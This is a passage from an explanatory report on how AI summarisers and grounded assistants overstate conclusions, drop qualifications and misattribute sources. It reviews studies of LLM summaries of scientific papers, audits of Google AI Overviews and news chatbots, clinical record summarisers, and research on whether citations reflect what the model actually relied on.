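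Summaries can also help by removing wrong answers that the model would otherwise build on. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, GPT-4o did much better with one complete message than with a reminder at the end of a muddled conversation. But that message contained every detail the user had given, which a short summary rarely does. An assistant that keeps a link to the original document can reread it before answering a new question about velarin, instead of relying on its notes.

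## Why do summaries overstate conclusions and drop qualifications?

A summary can lose a condition even when the source is a single paragraph and entirely in the context window. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific papers from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. All but 600 were summaries of abstracts. The researchers looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader.

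- The summary drops a quantity or a limit to one group. For example, "75% of the patients improved" might become "the treatment helps patients".
- It moves a result from the past tense to the present. In one trial, drinking coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats. ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- It turns a description into advice. One paper said its results supported a Mediterranean diet for heart patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered".

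The researchers counted an overgeneralisation when a summary contained a broad conclusion of this kind and the original contained none. The table shows how often newer models did this when summarising 100 medical abstracts. They made a plain request, asked the model to work step by step, or told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
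| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Twenty of the 100 abstracts already had a broad conclusion, so a model could add one only to the other 80. Given a plain request, Llama added one to 71 of them.

Peters and Chin-Yee also counted summaries that narrowed a broad conclusion. These were far less common, but only 20 abstracts had a broad conclusion to narrow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 of 80 narrow conclusions (18%) and narrowed 3 of 20 broad ones (15%), which are similar rates. Llama narrowed only 2 of 20, so its errors clearly tended toward broadening.

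Across the models that were told to avoid inaccuracies, the instruction nearly doubled the odds that a summary would draw a broad conclusion, compared with a plain request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. The researchers compare the effect to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation or try other wordings of the warning.

One comparison used 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Because this figure compares odds, the difference in the share of summaries with a broad conclusion is less than fivefold. If the share had been 20% for the experts, for example, it would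 have been about 55% for the models.

### Do newer models still do it?

Nobody seems to have repeated this count with the models of late 2026, but researchers have tested newer models for a related error. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite single sentences and checked whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. The models rewrote scientific findings as news in one task and paraphrased sentences from chest X-ray reports in another. Each figure in the "less certain" columns below is the difference between two published figures.

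| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | X-ray: more certain | X-ray: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |

Most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, but with science news, GPT-5.4 weakened twice as many claims as it strengthened. Weakening a claim is also an error, because it may lead a reader to ignore a well-supported finding.

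A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, made these comparisons. Certainty is hard to judge, and the 129 people who rated a sample of the same pairs often disagreed with each other. The model's ratings were closer to the group's average than a typical person's were. Belem and colleagues also tested five smaller models on whole abstracts. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. They have not checked that part of the method against human ratings in the same way.

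One of the two studies measures how broad conclusions are, and the other measures how certain they are. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate of broad conclusions in 2025, yet it raised and lowered certainty about equally often when it rewrote single scientific sentences. For example, "the drug may help patients" is less certain but broader than "the drug definitely helped these 48 patients." A reviewer who looks only for missing hedges will not notice that a summary has extended a result to new people.

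A third study suggests that the next generation of ChatGPT still favoured broad wording. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked people and models to choose which of four sentences best reported a significant, medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its responses, compared with 6% of the people who made a choice. Most people preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", as did DeepSeek-V3.1. The study did not test how they write summaries, so these figures show a preference and not an error rate.

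*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports a more favourable result. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 summarised a clinical consensus on knee rehabilitation in up to 300 words, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the experts'. However, the researchers generated each summary only once, and a small test can easily miss a real difference.

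### Which losses are errors?

A dropped detail or a change of tense is not always a mistake. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that whether an overgeneralisation is a mistake depends on what the summary is for. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some broad statements are justified and useful. Their method compares the wording of two texts, and it could count a conclusion as broad even if it contained "may" or "suggests". It also counted DeepSeek's change from "was associated" to "is associated" in a summary about weight-loss surgery. The percentages therefore show how often the wording became broader, not how often it would mislead someone.

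One of their examples, from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people, shows the difference. The table breaks the researchers' conclusion into parts and shows which ones appear in one claim from Llama 3.3's summary. It covers only that claim, and the rest of the summary may include some of the missing details.

| Part | Original conclusion | Llama's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Youths with type 2 diabetes | Kept |
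| Quantity | A weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg | Lost |
| Certainty | "Was superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar | "Is an effective and safe treatment option" |
| Time | 26 weeks | Lost |
| Condition | With or without metformin or basal insulin, two other treatments | Lost |
| Other result | No effect on body mass index | Lost |

The summary can fairly leave out the other treatments. The trial included patients with and without them, so a reader who doesn't know about them is unlikely to make a different decision. The velarin summary in the first section also left out a condition about other medicines, but that was an error, because the drug helped only patients who took no other preventive. Whether a summary can omit a condition depends on how the condition affects the result, so a reviewer can't decide by the type of detail alone.

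Leaving out the dose is also fair for most readers, since a doctor would look it up before prescribing. The time limit matters more. Diabetes treatment usually lasts for years, and a doctor who knows that the trial ran for 26 weeks might look for longer studies first.

The change in certainty is the most serious. "Superior to placebo" means the drug did better than a dummy treatment in this trial. Llama's "effective and safe" sounds like a general verdict, and the conclusion doesn't mention safety, although the abstract may report side effects elsewhere. A parent who read only Llama's claim could reasonably stop asking about risks.

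Whether a summary should include the body mass index result depends on the reader. Many people know drugs of this type for weight loss, so a family hoping for that would need to know that the trial found no effect. A summary for a doctor interested only in blood sugar can omit the result without harm.

A useful test is therefore whether the missing detail would change what the reader does. Full Fact found that chatbots failed this test when they gave one rule for all four UK nations, because the rule was wrong for people in some of them. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for checking summaries of hospital records, automates a similar test. It assesses whether each sentence in the record belongs in the summary and, separately, whether its content is there. It learns what belongs from summaries that clinicians wrote. This gives it a practical standard, but if those clinicians regularly left out something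 important, the system would learn to accept that omission.

Llama could have been just as brief without overstating this result. Its claim has 18 words, and a more faithful one needs only 17: "In youths with type 2 diabetes, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks."

### What makes the wording too confident?

Shortening is one likely source of overstatement, but it cannot be the only one. A model that has to shorten a text can remove "the evidence suggests that" and still have a complete sentence. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound too certain, even after they allowed for the model and for changes in meaning. But when they looked only at rewrites within one word of the original length, several models still made about half of the news sentences more certain. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that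 models also changed the meaning of essays when asked only to correct the grammar, a task that doesn't call for shortening.

Models may also have learned the style of headlines and press releases from their training text. When asked to write as if for a newspaper, Claude Haiku 4.5 distorted the certainty of 75% of scientific findings, compared with 48% when it paraphrased them. It used phrases typical of science journalism and stronger verbs such as "discovered". This experiment shows that the requested style affects the result, but not where the model learned that style. Testing that would require training similar models with and without such text, which none of these studies did.

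Human ratings used in post-training may also encourage overstatement. Developers often ask people to choose between two answers, train a reward model to predict their choices, and then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models trained this way used more words that strengthen a claim than words that weaken it, while models without this training did the opposite. The reward model in the study gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with strengthening words 0.82, and hedged statements even less.

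The human ratings showed a similar pattern. People marked down hedged answers, but they did not prefer boastful ones, which appeared slightly more often among the answers they rejected. These preferences would favour "velarin reduces headaches" over both "velarin may reduce headaches" and "velarin definitely reduces headaches". In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), every reward model the researchers tested preferred answers with high stated confidence.

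This is good evidence about answers to questions, where a hedge expresses the assistant's own doubt. Applying it to summaries is still conjecture, because these studies did not ask models to preserve a source's certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which was only a research preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. They suggest it may have had less of this training, but one model is weak evidence for that.

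The last proposed cause is that a model's wording does not reliably reflect its internal uncertainty. Researchers can estimate that uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, or by asking it the same question many times and checking how often the answers conflict. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score for how closely a model's wording matches this uncertainty. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means no connection. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

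Other tests had similar results. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on average across 30 models, the confidence a model expressed was only weakly linked to its internal confidence. Models trained to follow instructions often reported more confidence but were less well calibrated. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several ways of measuring confidence on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, and the percentages that models stated were the worst. So an assistant's statement that it is "95%" sure of a summary is poor evidence that the summary is accurate.

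The mismatch between a model's wording and its internal confidence is well established, but there is little sign that it causes overstatement in summaries. A summary is supposed to convey the doubt in the source, not the model's own. A model could be certain that velarin works and still copy the word "preliminary". Belem and colleagues asked models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and the answers did not predict whether the models would strengthen or weaken that claim when they rewrote it.

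### Don't people exaggerate too?

Researchers often overstate their own results. Medical researchers call this "spin", and *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* found it in 107 of 128 abstracts. The most common type was causal language, which appeared in 53% of the abstracts. One abstract said that a hormone "increases" oxygen in the brain, based on a before-and-after study of seven patients. Such a study has no comparison group, so it can't rule out other reasons for the change.

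Some reports of randomised trials also overstate their conclusions. According to *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials*, the abstract's conclusion was stronger than the full text's in 13% of the papers, and 21% extended their conclusions inappropriately, for example to a wider population. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a language model rated 44.6% of 663 abstracts as having possible or probable spin, and the rate was lower among more recent abstracts.

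An assistant that faithfully summarises an exaggerated abstract will repeat the exaggeration, and checking the summary against the abstract will not reveal it. Peters and Chin-Yee found broad conclusions in 88 of 100 abstracts from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, compared with 20 of 100 from medical journals. They did not assess whether those conclusions were justified.

Reports on their own study also overstated its findings. Utrecht University's press release *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* said that the models produced "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the paper had counted broader conclusions and had not checked whether they were true. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five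 times more likely than human experts to oversimplify. The comparison with experts used only 600 of those summaries, and none came from Llama.

People also exaggerate, so a human summary is not automatically safer, but human exaggeration doesn't fully explain what the models do. Belem and colleagues applied their measure to news reports of the same scientific findings and found a change in certainty in 23.9% of them. For the five main models they tested, the figure ranged from 44.3% to 75.3%. The comparison is rough because journalists had more context and different aims, but it suggests that the models were not just reproducing the average level of distortion in science news.

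### What reduces overstatement?

A specific instruction seems to work better than a general warning, but still not well enough. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, certainty changed in 41.9% of news rewrites, down from 64.3%, and in 40.1% of paraphrases, down from 50.6%. The instruction about certainty made increases roughly as common as decreases, which removes the overall bias, but about two in five sentences were still stronger or weaker than their source.

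The evidence on temperature conflicts. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and recommended a low setting. In the 2026 study, temperature 0 increased distortion for every model, mostly by making claims more certain. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so both results may be right. As in the earlier velarin example, temperature 0 helps only if the faithful wording has the highest score.

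Advice about which model to use also goes out of date quickly. In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude because its summaries stayed closest to the originals. A year later, in a different test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the worst models at preserving the source's level of certainty when rewriting news.

They also suggested that developers make assistants report results in the past tense. This would reduce overgeneralisations as they define them, but it may not protect readers. In the later survey by Peters and colleagues, people without advanced degrees rated past-tense conclusions as only somewhat less general than present-tense ones, while psychologists and biomedical researchers distinguished them much more sharply. A scientist may read "Velarin reduced headaches" as a result that applies to one trial, while a patient may read it as a reason to take the drug. Naming the group,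 as in "in 48 adults with chronic migraine", relies less on the reader's knowledge of scientific style.

Users can also ask for a study's limitations or for a longer summary. Neither the 2025 study nor its 2026 successor tested a request for limitations. Shorter rewrites were linked to greater certainty, so a longer summary might help, but the researchers did not compare the same summary at several lengths. A longer summary also contains more claims, each of which can be wrong.

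Repeatedly rewriting a summary can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased a sentence from an X-ray report, it made the sentence more certain in 20% of cases. After it had paraphrased its own output for five rounds, the figure was 40%. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. A user who wants a simpler or shorter version of a medical summary should therefore give the assistant the original document again instead of asking it to rewrite its last answer.

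## How often do deployed assistants misreport their sources?

Published error rates for grounded assistants range from under 2% to over 80%. Much of that spread arises because some researchers counted single claims, others whole answers, and others users who had noticed a mistake. The most detailed count covers Google's AI Overviews, which Google says reach more than 2 billion people.

### Claims in Google's AI Overviews

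For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an Overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers saved each Overview and the text of the pages it cited. A language model then split the Overviews into atomic claims and compared each claim with all the pages its Overview cited. This gave 98,020 verdicts across 7,491 Overviews.

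| Label in the paper | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree with each other | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page says 2023) | 1.4% |
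| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages describe a fly-by) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page contains the claim | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the first two groups as supported and the other three, 11.0% of all claims before rounding, as unsupported. They could have divided the groups differently. The Oscars example counts as supported because it is classed as "vague", although the only page with a finishing time was about the previous year. If vague claims also counted as unsupported, the unsupported rate would be 15.4%.

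The label "Omitted" means that the cited pages lack the claim, not that the Overview left something out. As in the velarin example, checking only the claims in an answer cannot reveal a missing qualification, so the 11.0% does not measure how often Overviews drop conditions. It also measures faithfulness rather than accuracy, since AXS may well sell Coachella tickets even if no cited page says so.

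Some of the claims counted as unsupported may have been supported by pages whose text the researchers did not collect. These pages, from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, made up about 14% of the citations. Around 60% of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported every one of these claims, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is generous, because it counts claims as supported even when another cited page contradicted them.

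Claims based on live information could also fail the check even if they had been right. When someone searches for "weather today", the Overview may show figures from Google's own weather feed. By the time the researchers' software opened the cited page, often hours later, the forecast had changed. Largely for this reason, only 48% of claims in the Climate category passed. Claims about school closures had the same problem. Some of these cases could remain in the 5.3%, so even that figure is not a strict minimum.

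The searches came from one location in the United States, and about half were about sports. Only 74 of the Overviews were about health, and 94.8% of the claims in them had support, the highest share of any category.

### From claims to answers

An 11% error rate sounds tolerable for a single claim, but people read whole answers. The Overviews contained 12.9 claims on average. If every claim had an independent 89% chance of being supported, the share of Overviews with no unsupported claims would be about

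> 0.89^12.9 ≈ 0.22, or 22%

In practice, 41.9% of Overviews had no unsupported claims, compared with the 22% expected if errors were independent. Overviews ranged from no claims to 64, and accounting for the short ones would raise the 22% somewhat, but probably not enough to close the gap. Errors also clustered within Overviews. The 10,816 unsupported claims appeared in 4,350 Overviews, an average of about 2.5 each, while independent errors would have affected roughly 5,800. In 205 Overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support. Someone who finds one unsupported claim in an Overview therefore has a reason to check the others more carefully.

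Part of this clustering is probably an artefact of the method. If a forecast page has changed, an Overview that lists the temperature, wind speed and chance of rain can fail on all three claims. Several claims could also fail together if an Overview relied on a YouTube video that the researchers did not collect.

The 41.9% may also be too high, because an Overview counts as fully supported if every claim the model extracted from it passed, even if the model missed one that would have failed. In a check of 100 Overviews, the model had missed at least one fact in 62. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts on individual claims, and the two wrong verdicts were both too lenient.

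Setting these doubts aside, 11% of claims were unsupported, but in the same data 58% of Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

### Overviews on medical questions

A second audit of the same product gave a much worse result. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in mid-September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations that OpenAI published with marking criteria written by physicians. Google showed an Overview for 96.4% of the questions.

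About half of the 24,060 statements in these Overviews had a citation that the researchers could check. Another 20.8% made a factual claim with no citation, and the rest were headings, conversational text or statements whose cited pages could not all be opened. The HallOumi classifier found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check. It was stricter than human reviewers, so the researchers corrected for this and estimated that 56.7% had support. The correction is based on 100 statements, so the estimate has a wide margin, from 45% to 69%.

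One unsupported statement appeared in an answer to a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages included that instruction.

Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of health claims six months earlier. Google may have changed its model in between, but the two teams also measured different things. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the Overview. Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages attached to each statement, so a true statement with the wrong link would fail. Each of their statements could also contain several claims. If a statement contained three, each with an independent 94.8% chance of support, all three would be supported only 85% of the time, which accounts for some but far from all of the gap.

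Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's questions were much simpler. Theirs averaged 44 words, and many described a medical situation in detail. But support in their own results fell only from 52.2% for the least complex questions to 46.3% for the most complex, so complexity as they measured it doesn't explain much. The choice of checker probably matters too. They report that Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, used the same classifier in another evaluation of AI Overviews and found support for 67% of statements. Xu and colleagues had found support for 89% using a different model as the checker.

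The medical audit also comes closer to measuring what answers leave out. GPT-4.1 scored each Overview against the physicians' criteria for that question. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and warning signs. Even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content and 11% for errors.

A low completeness score does not mean that the Overviews often left out qualifications in their sources, because the physicians listed what a good answer should contain, not what the cited pages said. An Overview could lose points for leaving out advice that none of its sources gave. The physicians had also written the criteria for chatbot answers, which were slightly longer than the Overviews. Only some omissions would matter a great deal to a patient.

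The errors that did appear could be serious. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews contained one. For example, an answer might recommend blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On questions about emergencies, 94.9% of Overviews referred the user to care with the right urgency.

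### News answers

News organisations have tested chatbots by asking their own journalists to mark the answers. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest such test. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions about current affairs, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They collected the answers in May and June 2025.

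The journalists marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated a problem "significant" if it could materially affect the answer, for example an inaccuracy that would mislead the reader. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a problem of some kind in 81%. The table shows the share of each assistant's answers that had significant problems. The figures for facts and context come from the counts in the EBU's appendix, and the facts column leaves out problems with direct quotations.

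| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Facts | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had the worst overall result because of its sourcing, even though it had the lowest rate of significant factual problems. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited a source in a way that was wrong or impossible to verify, for example by writing "according to Radio France" and linking to something else. These failures matter to anyone who wants to check an answer, but an answer without a link can still be true, so the headline figure of 45% is not the share of news answers that were false.

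The instructions may have contributed to Gemini's result. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material "where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have complied by naming the broadcaster without using its pages. Ordinary users would be less likely to make that request.

The journalists found all three errors that the first section describes. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity invented quotations from the union and the city council. Radio-Canada found that Copilot overstated the White House's explanation of its tariffs by presenting it as fact, although several economists had disputed it.

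In the clearest case of a missing qualification, ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader of the answer would think climate change had intensified 11% of the events, when it had intensified 86% of those the researchers could assess.

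Copilot had the most trouble with context, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was because it gave the shortest answers. If so, shorter answers may contain fewer claims that can be wrong but leave out more qualifications.

The share of answers with a significant problem also varied widely between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%. Assistants may work better in some languages than in others, but some journalists may also have marked more strictly. Each broadcaster assessed only about 120 answers, so some of the variation may be due to chance. The broadcasters also have an interest in the results, which the EBU and its members used to press regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism (EBU, 2025).

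Only the BBC had earlier results to compare. Of the answers it evaluated from December 2024, 51% had a significant problem, compared with 37% by the middle of 2025. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that drop could be due to chance. The second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants, and replaced some paid products with free ones.

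ChatGPT was running GPT-4o at the time, and Gemini was running Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which are now old models. When Full Fact questioned chatbots daily in 2026, as described earlier, it found many accurate answers, but it used different questions and criteria, so the two results don't show how much the assistants have improved.

### Patient records and clinical notes

Hospitals now use assistants that summarise a patient's record inside the software where doctors read it. *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), by the digital health company Yesil Science, describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues about one of these assistants, Epic IP Insights, in a group of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science, the researchers collected 706 of the assistant's summaries and used an automatic detector to check 40,452 claims in 671 of them. The detector flagged 11.79%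 of the claims as hallucinations.

This rate is close to the 11.0% for AI Overviews, but the hospital summaries were much longer. They averaged about 60 claims each, so a typical summary would contain seven flagged claims, compared with 1.4 in an Overview. In a test on only five summaries, the detector agreed with physicians on 97% of claims. If all the disagreements were false alarms, and the detector raised them at the same rate in the other summaries, the real rate would be nearer 9%.

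The tool used an average of 5.8% of a patient's notes. This figure doesn't measure how many important facts the summaries missed, although Yesil Science calls it "cherry-picking". A tool may use only a few notes by design. For example, *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego Health that summarised only certain types of note, such as discharge summaries and emergency physicians' notes. That tool ran the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle at most 8,192 tokens, including its own output.

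Bodanki and colleagues also had the tool write 385 summaries a second time. Yesil Science reports that only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Two different summaries can both be faithful, but a doctor who reads only one may miss a fact that appears in the other.

In a Stanford pilot described in *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes of AI-Generated Hospital Course Summaries*, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a summary of each patient's stay every night from August to October 2025, using the notes written so far. Physicians received the drafts by email and could use them or not. They recorded omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations separately, and judged how much harm each draft could do if nobody edited it. The researchers concluded that such systems could enter clinical care "with minimal safety risk", according to epocrates (2026), a medical reference service, but that conclusion depends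 on busy physicians noticing what a draft had left out.

*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a New York pilot covering 100 admissions that used an AI tool built into Epic's software. It reports that senior doctors found more inaccuracies in summaries that began as AI drafts than in those junior doctors had written. The comparison is useful because doctors' summaries also contain mistakes, so an error rate for the AI alone doesn't show whether a hospital would be better off without it.

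Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Their source is a conversation, so a reviewer has nothing to reread unless someone keeps a recording or transcript. In a trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey said they had seen hallucinations, including medicines, allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had mentioned. A fifth of that group, or about 9% of all respondents, said this happened frequently. One doctor also said the tool had emphasised the more minor of the problems discussed, an error that a search for invented facts would miss.

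At the other extreme, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* reports a hallucination rate of 1.47%. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise transcripts of English-language consultations with family doctors, and classed 44% of the hallucinations as major. TORTUS, which sells software that summarises consultations, promotes the framework as its own and has built it into its product.

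The two figures are compatible. If 1.47% of the sentences in a scribe's notes were invented, each note had 20 sentences, and the errors were independent, about a quarter of the notes would contain an invented sentence. A doctor who used the scribe for 20 patients would almost certainly receive at least one. A survey could then find that most doctors had seen hallucinations even though more than 98% of sentences were correct.

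### Why the rates cannot be ranked

These percentages don't all count the same thing, so ranking them doesn't show that one product is safer than another. The table lists what each one counts.

| Study | Product | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, spring 2026 | Claims with no support in any cited page, or with conflicting sources | 11.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | The same Overviews | Answers with at least one such claim | 58.1% |
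| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, September 2026 | Statements not supported by their own citations | 43.3% |
| EBU | Four free chatbots, mid-2025 | Answers with a significant problem, including missing links | 45% |
| Yesil Science, on Bodanki and colleagues | Epic IP Insights | Claims that a detector flagged | 11.8% |
| *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* | An ambient scribe | Staff who reported seeing hallucinations | 47% |

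The first two rows describe the same answers, but the rate is five times as high when the unit is answers instead of claims. The 11.0% is a share of claims and the EBU's 45% is a share of answers, so they don't show that Overviews are four times as reliable as chatbots. On the closest measure, answers with at least one problem, the Overviews have the higher figure. That comparison isn't fair either, because one unsupported detail is enough to fail an Overview, while the EBU's journalists had to judge a problem significant.

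That threshold has a large effect of its own. If the journalists' minor complaints count, the EBU's rate rises from 45% to 81%.

Measured error rates can depend as much on the questions asked as on the product tested. 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU chose questions that its audiences had asked, Xu and colleagues used trending searches, and Agnoli and colleagues used medical cases. A company could lower its product's measured error rate by testing it on easier questions.

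Model versions change too, so users may have a different version by the time a study of a product is published. Researchers testing a commercial service often can't tell which version they are using. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, used a service whose vendor did not disclose the underlying model or its settings. It warns against comparing its results directly with Asgari and colleagues' 1.47%, since the language, the type of document, the input and the system all differed.

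Comparisons within a study are safer because the questions and the marking stay the same. The EBU's results are good evidence that Gemini had a bigger sourcing problem than the other three assistants in mid-2025, but they are poor evidence about Gemini today or about a tool that reads patient records in a hospital. An organisation that wants an error rate for its own use would have to test the current version on its own documents and count the errors that matter to its users.

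### Do sources reduce errors?

None of these audits retested a product on the same questions without its sources, so they can't show how many errors the sources prevented. The best evidence comes from experiments on models. In the *HalluHard* tests described earlier, web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on hard questions and lowered GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Search probably caused the improvement, because each model answered the same questions with and without it.

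The benefit of supplying documents depends on finding the right text. In Kim and Lee's study of South Korean law, the search often missed the relevant provisions, and the documents barely improved GPT-4o's answers. Joren and colleagues' experiments suggest that insufficient text can even make a model's answers worse.

The medical audit's result is more troubling for people who rely on citations, because Overviews with citations scored no better than those without. They scored 39.2% on accuracy and completeness combined, compared with 40.4% for those without, a difference small enough to be chance. Among the Overviews with citations, those whose statements had better support were no more accurate.

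The sources may still have been useful. The two groups of Overviews answered different questions. Overviews without citations were more common for long and complex questions, which might have lowered their scores, but also for high-risk questions, on which Overviews scored better than average. Google's system may also have used web pages without citing them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may instead write an answer largely from learned knowledge, after which the system looks for pages to attach to it. In that case, a citation would show the user where to read more, but not where the answer came from. Telling these explanations apart would require putting the same questions to Gemini with and without retrieval.

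## Can citations and automatic checks catch the errors?

Citations and automatic checks catch some errors, but both work better on invented facts than on missing qualifications. To check a citation, the user has to open the page and find the relevant sentence. Automatic checks use software to compare the answer with the source, either before the user sees the answer or later in an audit.

### What a citation shows

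A user may take a citation to mean that the page supports the claim, or that the assistant got the claim from that page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate properties, support and reliance. A model relies on a document only if the document helped cause it to make the claim.

In one of their examples, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A citation to the first document supports the answer, but the user can't tell whether the model took the answer from that document or produced it from its training and then found a matching source. A citation to the second document has a working link to a page about Berlin, but the page doesn't support the answer.

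Such mismatches are more likely if a system looks for pages after writing the answer, as Google's may do for AI Overviews. Some systems give the model documents before it answers but still choose the citations afterwards. In others, the model cites documents as it writes, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that the answer relies on them. A link may also support only half of a sentence. If an answer says "velarin reduced headache days and is safe for long-term use", a page about the velarin trial would support the claim about headache days but not the one about long-term safety.

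Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited its sources. The researchers then added those two words to the end of an unrelated passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. The model cited the Nixon passage alongside the two genuine sources.

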